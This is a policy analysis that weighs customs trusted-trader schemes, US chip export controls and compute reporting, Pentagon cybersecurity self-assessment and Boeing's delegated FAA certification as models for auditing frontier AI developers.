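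Customs officials can learn a lot from a modest sample because traders file so many declarations. If an importer makes 10,000 declarations a year and 2 percent are false, an official who checks 150 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false declaration. A frontier AI developer may make only a handful of major release decisions in a year, each involving a different model and different tests, so auditors can't learn much by sampling them.

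Other parts of a developer's work happen often enough to sample, such as staff access to model weights, alerts from systems that monitor AI agents, and approvals of training runs. A regulator could borrow from Trust and Check by offering faster reviews to a developer that provides continuous access to records of this work. This would help the regulator check whether the company follows its routine procedures, but not whether its most dangerous model is safe to release.

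The third advantage is that customs officials can open a container and count the goods, which often reveals any mismatch with the shipping record. They can also compare the importer's declaration with documents from the carrier, the seller, the bank and the exporting country. Outsiders can test an AI model, but if they fail to get dangerous help from it, they haven't shown that a more skilled user would fail too. Most other evidence comes from the developer's own computers, so an incident that the developer never logged may leave no trace that an outsider can find.

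Customs agencies also have decades of violations to learn from, though poor records can make them less useful. In CBP's log of incidents involving CTPAT members, 39 percent of the records didn't describe what officers had seized. Frontier developers have a much shorter history, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that people disagree about what counts as a violation. A regulator would need to define the term and collect several years of consistent reports before a clean record could be good evidence that a developer deserves trust.

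Even a good record of ordinary violations may be of little use in judging the risk of catastrophe. CTPAT's original purpose was to stop terrorists from using cargo, including to bring in a weapon of mass destruction, but the incidents in its log mostly involve drugs, counterfeit goods and similar contraband. They can show whether a company's seals and staff checks work against common smugglers, but not how well they would work against a determined terrorist group. An AI developer's record of late reports and minor security lapses would have the same weakness as evidence about its most dangerous models.

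## Trusted data centres and compute reporting

The United States has already tried to give data centres trusted status, through its export controls on AI chips. Exporters need a licence to send the most advanced chips to many countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, mainly wants to keep the chips from helping China's military. Checking the chips once at the border is not enough, because a data centre uses them for years after they arrive and customers in other countries can rent them over the internet.

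### Validated end users

Normally an exporter applies to BIS for a licence before shipping controlled goods. Under validated end-user (VEU) authorisation, which dates from 2007, officials vet a foreign buyer once, and exporters can then ship approved items to it without individual licences. The original scheme covers buyers in China and India. Officials scrutinise validated end users mostly at admission, as customs authorities do with authorised economic operators.

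BIS extended the scheme to data centres in an October 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024). Operators could apply from any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. The applicant had to list its current and potential customers and disclose any dealings with blacklisted organisations. It also had to describe its physical security, cybersecurity and staff access, and explain how much computing power each intended use required. Its government had to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then decided on each application and could attach conditions, such as a limit on the computing power sold to companies from countries of concern. BIS expected only about ten applications.

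An approved operator had to report to BIS twice a year on the chips it held, when they arrived and who received them, how it was using its computing power, and what each customer was doing with that power. It also had to let US officials review its records on site.

An inspector can check the first two items much like a customs declaration, by counting the chips in the building and comparing their serial numbers with the exporter's records. The other two are closer to self-assessment, because an operator knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but may have to rely on the customer to say what the chips are computing.

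### The diffusion rule

Three months later, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers of countries. The United States and 18 allies would have kept almost unrestricted access. Macau and countries under an arms embargo would have had almost none. Every other country would have faced a cap.

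The rule set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of 15,832. Each country in the middle tier could expect licences for 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s.

Companies with trusted status could avoid these caps, and the rule divided that status into two types. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a universal validated end user, from the United States or certain allies, could build data centres around the world under a single authorisation. A national validated end user could build only in specified places and up to a specified size.

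Even the most trusted companies had limits. An American universal validated end user had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than 25 percent outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country, such as Brazil. National validated end users had quarterly caps, which BIS set to keep their clusters about a year behind the size needed for the most advanced models. Companies with a good record got faster access, and the caps limited the damage if BIS had trusted the wrong one.

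Nobody found out whether this worked. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports. BIS formally rescinded the rule and abolished data-centre VEU in November 2026. The general VEU scheme survives, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

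### Losing status without a violation

The general scheme's best-known members were the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, which Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* mentions as beneficiaries. At the end of August 2025, BIS announced that it would remove both from the list on 31 December. It called the status a loophole that let foreign companies send American equipment to China without licences while American competitors could not, but it didn't accuse either company of breaking the rules. BIS said it would license the equipment needed to run the existing factories, but not to expand or upgrade them. The companies then had to rely on approvals that last a year.

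The VEU rules permit this, since BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the status without showing a violation. A government needs that freedom if its view of a country changes. But a company has less reason to behave well if it may lose the status anyway. In the earlier example, a status worth 8 a year for five years let the regulator deter violations by inspecting only 17 percent of the time. Suppose that after the first year, the company has an even chance each year of keeping the status, however well it behaves. The status is then worth 15.5 instead of 40, and the required inspection rate rises to 28 percent.

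Officials can also trust the wrong buyers. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China case by case. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Baker McKenzie, 2026) lists the conditions, including independent testing in the United States, customer checks and safeguards on remote access. By May, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation that found that some of the approved buyers and server assemblers had ties to blacklisted companies or military suppliers.

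### Renting restricted chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. Data centres grew quickly in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, partly to serve this demand.

In November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule on such rentals, effective on the 19th. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s, according to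 National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Capacity at several sites counts together if the operator links them to work as one.

The rule also applies to chips that have already arrived. An operator that starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit needs permission for that change of use. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

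BIS can't inspect every data centre, so it has made chip sellers responsible for much of the checking. A seller must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption is useful when the firm under scrutiny holds the evidence, because withholding it can stop the sale. A regulator could likewise presume that a frontier developer lacks a required safeguard until the developer produces the records.

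The rule still has large gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips aren't exported. It also exempts computing power that a customer uses only to recommend products or content, once the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. This exemption depends on honest reports, because a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model.

Its legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress never passed. BIS also now maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company was the remote user of more than 50 percent of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that violators should report themselves. Companies that thought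 the rentals were legal had no reason to do so earlier.

BIS has kept a form of trusted status but changed the tests for it. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier reports each month. Holland & Knight describe a similar exception for preapproved entities in the United Arab Emirates. An American parent company is easy to verify, but it is weaker evidence of a data centre's controls than the inspections and usage reports that BIS has just abolished.

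### Megaspeed and Nvidia's location checks

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, shows how slowly the US government can act on suspicions about a buyer. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether the company had violated export controls. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents visited the company with Singaporean officials. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation and has announced no charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

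The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) reports that the department cited a significant risk of diversion. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* notes that the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, while the administration tried to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The New York Times also reported that the Justice Department took over after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the Commerce investigators. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

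Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), argues that the blacklisting will have little effect because BIS left out a provision covering foreign-made chips. He may overstate the problem, because the new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand should still apply to many sales of advanced chips.

Smuggling AI chips could be so profitable that weak enforcement would not deter it. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $600,000 internationally but reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. A smuggler who diverts 100 racks could gain about $220 million before expenses. If the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the penalty would have to reach about $2.2 billion to deter them.

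Nvidia has responded by expanding its own checks. It will require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, and plans physical inspections after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, and that Nvidia hasn't announced any penalties for customers who don't comply.

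The software estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in China. A slow reply is less informative, because network congestion can also delay replies from nearby chips. The software uses security features built into the hardware to confirm that the reply comes from the right chip.

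Location checks can detect that a chip has been moved, or at least that it has stopped responding, but they can't identify who is renting it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Even a perfect count would not show whether a Chinese company was using the chips remotely.

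Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, since it earns money from the customers it checks. A regulator could still use Nvidia's data, but it would need direct access to the measurements and its own inspectors to check a sample.

### Who has to report computing power

Export controls track chips, but a regulator needs reports on training runs to learn which companies are training the most capable models. BIS proposed requiring such reports in September 2024, under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Each quarter, an American company would have had to tell BIS if it planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations in the next six months. It would also have had to report any computing cluster with fast internal connections that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. BIS would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the model and the results of safety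 tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had adopted the rule, and the proposal never took effect.

Reports from developers alone would miss a company that doesn't report. In January 2024, BIS therefore proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Banks have similar "know-your-customer" duties to prevent money laundering. The proposal offered a kind of trusted status: a provider with a strong programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. BIS never adopted this rule either. The customer checks in its November 2026 rule mainly concern who owns the customer, not how dangerous the customer's model might be.

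The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 ask developers to estimate the total before they begin the main training run. California's SB 53 uses a higher threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers it covers, but doesn't require them to report their totals routinely.

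| Scheme | Threshold | Who reports or applies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting proposal, 2024 | Training run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 a second | Developer or cluster owner | Never adopted |
| US cloud proposal, 2024 | Foreign customer trains a large model with cyber risks | Cloud provider | Never adopted |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations in total | Developer | In force |
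| US rule on rented chips, 2026 | More than 12 million TPP for companies from listed countries | Chip exporter or data-centre operator, for a licence | In force |

### Counting one training run in two ways

The Commission's guidelines let a developer estimate computing power from the model or from the hardware. Take a developer that trains a model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, on 35 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text it reads. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is

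6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.05 × 10^26 operations

Now suppose the developer used 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so the run uses only 35 percent of that peak. The cluster then does

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second

and reaches the same total in 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

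An inspector can compare the two counts with records that the developer needs for its own work.

| Figure | Record to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Saved model and its design file | Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token |
| Tokens | Training log | A log of the final run can omit earlier attempts |
| Chips and days | Cluster schedule, purchase records, cloud bills | The schedule may include idle time and failed runs |
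| Peak speed | Manufacturer's specifications | Speed can double when chips use less precise numbers |
| Share of peak in use | Readings from the chips during the run | Developers often calculate it from the model count |

A false figure in the last row can hide underreporting. Suppose the developer reports only 20 trillion tokens, which lowers the model count to 6 × 10^25 operations, well below California's threshold. The cluster schedule still shows 100,000 chips working for 35 days, but the developer can make the counts agree by claiming that the chips ran at 20 percent of their peak instead of 35. If it calculated that percentage from the number of tokens, the hardware count merely repeats the model count. The inspector needs a separate measurement of how heavily the chips were used, such as the chips' own activity readings or a short repeat of the run on the same hardware.

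Electricity bills provide an outside check on the size and length of the run. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, the cluster draws 140 megawatts and uses about 118 gigawatt-hours in 35 days, which a utility would have on record. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But the bills don't show whether the electricity went to one large training run, several small ones, or ordinary customer use.

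The EU guidelines also let a developer use any method that it judges accurate to within 30 percent. This margin makes no difference to how EU law treats the example model, because the model's total is about ten times the threshold. It matters near a threshold, where a developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations could really have used 11.7 × 10^24. The margin would also weaken the inspector's comparison. In the example of the misreported tokens, the counts of 6 × 10^25 and 10.5 × 10^25 look contradictory, but a true figure of 7.5 × 10^25 would be within 30 percent of both. An inspector should therefore ask for the underlying records even when the reported total meets the legal standard. The most demanding outside audits would also account for a company's use of all its chips.

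### What neither count catches

Both methods begin with a training run that the inspector knows about. A developer could stop a run at 6 × 10^25 operations and later resume from the saved model under a new name. Each run could then stay below 10^26 operations even though their total exceeded it. The EU and California add such stages together, but an inspector can do so only with a record of which model each run started from.

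Later training causes a similar problem. Developers now improve models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding good answers. If the example model generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts, that takes about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the original total, not counting the training on those attempts. A count based only on the original text would leave this out. The EU counts fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the generation of artificial training data. If another company modifies the model, the guidelines normally treat that company as a provider with its own duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power, though removing a model's safeguards can take much less.

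If the developer trains the model in three stages and rents from a different cloud provider for each, every provider sees about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, and no provider can tell from its own records that the full run exceeded 10^26. A regulator could add up the three stages if providers had to verify customers' identities and report large training jobs to the same office. This is the best argument for reviving the cloud proposal at a lower threshold.

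Training totals also leave out internal use. The example model needs about 10^12 operations to generate one token. At 10 percent of their peak speed, the same 100,000 chips could generate 10 million tokens a second, enough to run 200,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. Before releasing the model, a company could use these copies for its own research without changing its training total. Data-centre VEU required operators to report how they were using their computing power, which would have come closer to covering internal use.

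### Computing power as evidence of risk

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance when it set a threshold for the diffusion rule, according to Gibson Dunn. More compute generally makes models more capable, at least among models trained with similar methods. Regulators can also estimate training compute before there is a model to test. A compute threshold is therefore a practical way to decide which developers need closer attention, and it spares small companies that couldn't afford a training run above it.

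But as methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same ability. If the amount needed halves each year, a model as capable as the one in the example would take 2.6 × 10^25 operations after two years and 6.6 × 10^24 after four. The latter figure is below both the Californian and the EU thresholds. A small model can also learn from a larger one's answers, and a specialised biology model may be dangerous with far less training than a general-purpose one.

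BIS's rule on rented chips has a much lower threshold because it serves another purpose. At 35 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need about 12 years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule can therefore cover data centres that Chinese companies use to run or fine-tune models, as well as those large enough to train new ones. The threshold would also cover much ordinary business, so it would be a poor way to choose which developers to audit.

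Reported compute is a better guide to how much harm a model might do than to how likely that harm is. Two developers could report the same total even if one tested its model thoroughly and the other left its safeguards switched off. Accurate compute reports are also weak grounds for granting trusted status, because chips, bills and power use make large lies fairly easy to catch, which gives even untrustworthy developers a reason to report accurately.

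## Cybersecurity self-assessment by defence contractors

The US Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which keep sensitive military information on their own computers. For years it mostly relied on their word that they protected this information as their contracts required. It then designed a system of outside checks, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), but suspended most of them in July 2026, four months before it was due to begin phasing them into its contracts.

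### From attestation to certification

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) traces the security rules to 2016. A company that holds basic non-public information about a federal contract must meet 15 security requirements. One that holds controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as technical drawings, must meet 110, which come from a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard. In 2019 the department's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements for CUI. Congress told the department to create a common framework, and CMMC followed in 2020. The department cut CMMC's five levels to three in 2021, after complaints about cost and complexity.

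CMMC mainly changed who checks the requirements:

| Level | Information held | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company | Every year |
| 2 | CUI unrelated to defence | 110 | The company | Every three years |
| 2 | Defence-related CUI | 110 | An accredited outside firm | Every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 134 | Government assessors | Every three years |

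A company's level depends on how sensitive its information is, so a good record doesn't get it a lighter check. At every level, the company must affirm each year that it still meets the requirements.

Companies that hold CUI also report a score. They start with 110 points and lose one, three or five for each requirement they don't meet, so the lowest possible score is −203. Under earlier rules, a poor score was acceptable as long as the contractor reported it, according to Tevora's *CMMC Compliance Deadlines in 2026*. Under CMMC, companies are expected to meet every requirement. A company with at least 88 points can get a conditional pass at Level 2 if its remaining gaps are minor, but it must close them within 180 days.

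The department started requiring self-assessments in contracts in November 2025. It planned to add outside assessments in November 2026 and government assessments a year later. Since the suspension, officials can require only self-assessments in new contracts, as National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains. The underlying security requirements still apply, and government assessors check selected contractors. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* reports that a task force has discussed a narrower restart. The outside assessments were still on hold on 18 November, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on them.

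### How claims compared with controls

Some contractors have reported scores that were far too high. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself 104 points in January 2021. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. MORSECORP corrected the figure in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company, and paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

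The largest settlement so far under the Justice Department's cyber-fraud initiative came in November 2026, when the aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million. The government alleged that for long periods between 2018 and 2024 the companies had no proper security plans, left required controls unfinished and stored sensitive files with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met federal standards. They also allegedly failed to carry out and submit required assessments. A whistleblower started the case, according to Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026). A contractor can be liable for misstating its security even if nobody exploits the weakness, and Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the allegations in this case don't mention any specific cyberattack or data breach.

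Settlements don't show how common false scores are, because prosecutors and whistleblowers pursue the worst cases. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits CMMC's outside assessors, calls self-assessment "a failed methodology". It has an interest in that conclusion, but it admits that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, because security staff who report gaps to their bosses may look as if they have done their jobs badly. A company can therefore report a false score even when its executives want an accurate one.

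### What a false affirmation can cost

Contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity can be sued under the False Claims Act, which covers false claims for government money. A company that breaks this law can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The law also covers reckless disregard for the truth and deliberate ignorance of it, so the government doesn't have to prove that the company lied on purpose.

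Suppose a company can save $400,000 by skipping security work and falsely affirming that it did it. If the company would owe $4 million when caught, lying is profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is at least 10 percent. Few contractors are inspected that often, but their employees may know that the affirmation is false. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, or about $2 million to $3.9 million from a $13 million settlement. This raises the chance of detection without extra inspectors.

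The annual affirmation strengthens the threat, because a senior official has to vouch for the company's security. An official who signs without checking risks a charge of reckless disregard, so companies have less reason to avoid looking for violations. But CMMC also makes lying more tempting, since a company that admits to a serious gap can now lose the contract.

Holland & Knight (2026) says the affirmations are the government's main enforcement tool now that most outside assessments are suspended. Enforcement through them is slow. The ILC settlement, for example, came almost nine years after the earliest alleged false claims. The Cyber AB points out that contractors neglected the requirements even though the False Claims Act already applied to them.

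The act would have limited reach over AI developers because it protects government money. A developer that misleads the public about its safety tests may not have made a false claim for payment unless a federal contract depends on those tests. Some AI bills therefore include their own penalties for false statements.

### Cost, queues and paperwork

The Pentagon suspended the outside assessments mainly because of their cost to small suppliers. The federal Small Business Administration put the cost of compliance at about $593,800 for a company that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself (IBTimes UK's *Pentagon CMMC Pause Explained*). At the November hearing, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment itself and fixing any problems (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC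 Data Marking*).

Defenders of CMMC reply that much of this money pays for security that the contracts already required. The Small Business Administration's figures partly support them. If the two groups of companies are otherwise similar, the outside assessment accounts for only about a third of the higher figure. Hive Systems, which sells cybersecurity services, cites reporting by Federal News Network that contractors often complained to the Pentagon about software licences, specialised systems and documentation, as well as the assessments. If the suspension saves a company much more than an assessment and the preparation for it would cost, the company probably wasn't meeting its existing obligations.

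The shortage of assessors is harder to dismiss. IBTimes UK reports that more than 120,000 small contractors would have needed assessments from about 100 approved assessors. The Cyber AB counts over 110 assessment firms, with more than 1,100 certified individuals. Each assessment needs at least three of them, so they could form about 370 teams. To assess 120,000 companies every three years, each team would have to finish about two assessments a week. The Cyber AB says there would have been enough assessors by the end of 2028, when the full rollout was due. But GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for a shortage, and that frequent waivers could undermine the programme.

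Critics also say that CMMC rewards paperwork, and the Cyber AB partly agrees. Its staff had to satisfy 320 assessment objectives, and it thinks much of the documentation added little security. It also criticises the rule that a company must pay for a complete new assessment after any significant change to its network, because this discourages security upgrades. It proposes assessments that cover only the change, and lighter checks for companies that monitor their controls continuously.

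Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also wants to rely less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Under any periodic audit, a company can improve its security before the assessor arrives and let it lapse afterwards. Continuous monitoring would make this harder, but someone independent still has to check that the monitoring covers the right computers.

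*Reforming CMMC RFI*, a submission by Redspin, which sells assessments, proposes keeping independent checks for information that would do the most damage if exposed and using stronger self-attestation for the rest. This would be the cheapest way to ease the shortage, if the Pentagon can identify that information. Contractors at the November hearing complained that it often labels too much as CUI, which forces companies to protect entire systems for the sake of a few files.

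### RAND's options for AI developers

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, considered how the United States could get AI developers to protect their systems better against theft, misuse and sabotage. The researchers, who work at the research organisation RAND, studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found four elements that a regime needs:

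- **Leadership and institutional capacity:** the authority, money and expertise to run the regime.
- **Security requirements:** clear expectations for protecting systems, data and buildings.
- **Compliance verification:** audits, reports and other ways of checking whether companies meet the requirements.
- **Enforcement mechanisms:** penalties, or the loss of benefits.

Regimes with a weak element had less compliance and more security gaps, and CMMC fits this pattern. It had detailed requirements and a strong law against false claims, but it lacked the capacity to verify compliance at so many companies, and its leaders suspended outside checks before they became routine.

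Mitch and colleagues then compared four approaches for AI:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Voluntary certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
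| Self-regulation with help from government | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews, since nobody has tried all four approaches on AI developers. Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend on how dangerous frontier AI is. If it could cause a catastrophe, strict government standards may be worth their cost.

Even the strictest approach starts with the developer registering its model and assessing itself. The government then assigns it to a risk tier, and the developer submits a security plan for officials to review and approve. Officials also inspect the developer in person, and government hackers test its defences. Inspectors check the claims in the self-assessment, which doesn't itself determine whether the developer passes.

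Federal authorisation most resembles CMMC, because a company that wants government contracts has to meet the standard. Mitch and colleagues warn that developers may stay away if the requirements are too strict. The Pentagon gave a similar reason for suspending the CMMC assessments, but a large AI developer could easily afford a bill of $593,800. Authorisation would not cover any developer that doesn't sell to the government.

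The industry-run approach would let developers contribute technical knowledge, and they might take the rules more seriously if they helped write them. But the certifying body would need to attract members, so it would have a reason to keep its standards low. Under self-regulation, the government could still share intelligence about hackers, help vet employees and test companies' defences, but only for companies that want the help.

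### Why a model's safety is harder to self-assess

NIST's requirements mostly concern things that a company either does or doesn't do. One is multi-factor authentication, which means users need something besides a password to log in. To test it, an assessor can try to log in with only a password. Two competent assessors should usually reach the same answer, and a company that fails can fix the problem and test again. NIST wrote the requirement, so the company can't weaken it to get a better score.

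Nobody has a comparable list for judging whether a model is safe to release. If a model gives usable instructions for making a weapon in one out of 10,000 attempts, a developer that tries 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. The developer also has to decide how much danger is acceptable, which no test can settle, so two honest teams could disagree about whether to release the model even if they had the same results.

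False-statement laws are much less useful against a bad safety judgement than against a false factual claim. One engineer with a list of exceptions can disprove a company's affirmation that every account uses multi-factor authentication. If the company affirms that its model poses an acceptable risk, a prosecutor would have to show that its executives didn't believe this or had recklessly ignored the evidence.

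A regulator could make affirmations more useful by asking executives to affirm specific facts. For example, an executive could affirm that the company tested the version of the model it released, that it reported every test result, and that only certain employees could copy the model. Employees would know if these statements were false, and an auditor could check them against company records. Someone outside the company would still have to judge whether the tests were good enough.

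Even in cybersecurity, a contractor could meet all 110 requirements and still be breached by an attack that wasn't foreseen when the standard was written. The Cyber AB suggests adding tests in which hired hackers try to break into the contractor's systems. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to let outsiders attack its safeguards, including those on models it uses only inside the company.

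## Boeing and delegated aircraft certification

Some employees of American aircraft makers can approve designs and finished aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the country's aviation safety regulator, under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Defence contractors that assess their own cybersecurity can't issue approvals on the Pentagon's behalf. Boeing employees used ODA to approve much of the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then took away some of Boeing's powers, and by July 2026 it had returned them.

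### How delegation works

The FAA's two main kinds of certificate are the type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, and the airworthiness certificate, which confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer must show that its design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. Under ODA, the manufacturer's employees can make many of those findings for the FAA. For example, one Boeing engineer might calculate how much load a bracket can bear, and another, acting for the FAA, would check and accept the calculation.

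During the 737 MAX's certification, the FAA called these employees authorized representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing chose them, supervised them and paid their salaries. Before ODA began in 2005, the FAA appointed such people individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. ODA put company managers between the representatives and the FAA, partly so that the agency's experts would have fewer questions to answer.

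The FAA meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood work and keep safety-critical or novel features for itself. In practice, manufacturers do most of the certification work. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

The FAA delegates certification work mainly because it lacks staff. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior. It assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's airliner programmes. The FAA says its whole Aircraft Certification Service has more than 1,300 professionals, who oversee nearly all civil aircraft, engines and propellers in the United States. Boeing alone may have had more people acting for the FAA than the agency had in that service. Manufacturers' engineers also know their own designs better than officials can.

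The FAA says that it "has never allowed companies to police themselves or self-certify their aircraft". It adds that delegation under strict oversight multiplies the number of experts who check each aircraft, and that it remains directly involved in testing new and novel features. Its claim about self-certification is fair for the aircraft as a whole, since the FAA decides whether to issue the type certificate. The claim is less convincing for individual parts, because nobody outside Boeing has checked a part if one employee shows that it meets the rules, another accepts the evidence and the FAA never looks at it.

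### How MCAS became more dangerous

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could move the horizontal stabiliser, a wing-like surface at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times on the first flight, until the pilots lost control.

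Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013, a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to their minutes, emphasising it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan. Boeing replies that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and called it new, and the House committee accepts that it had done so in some documents.

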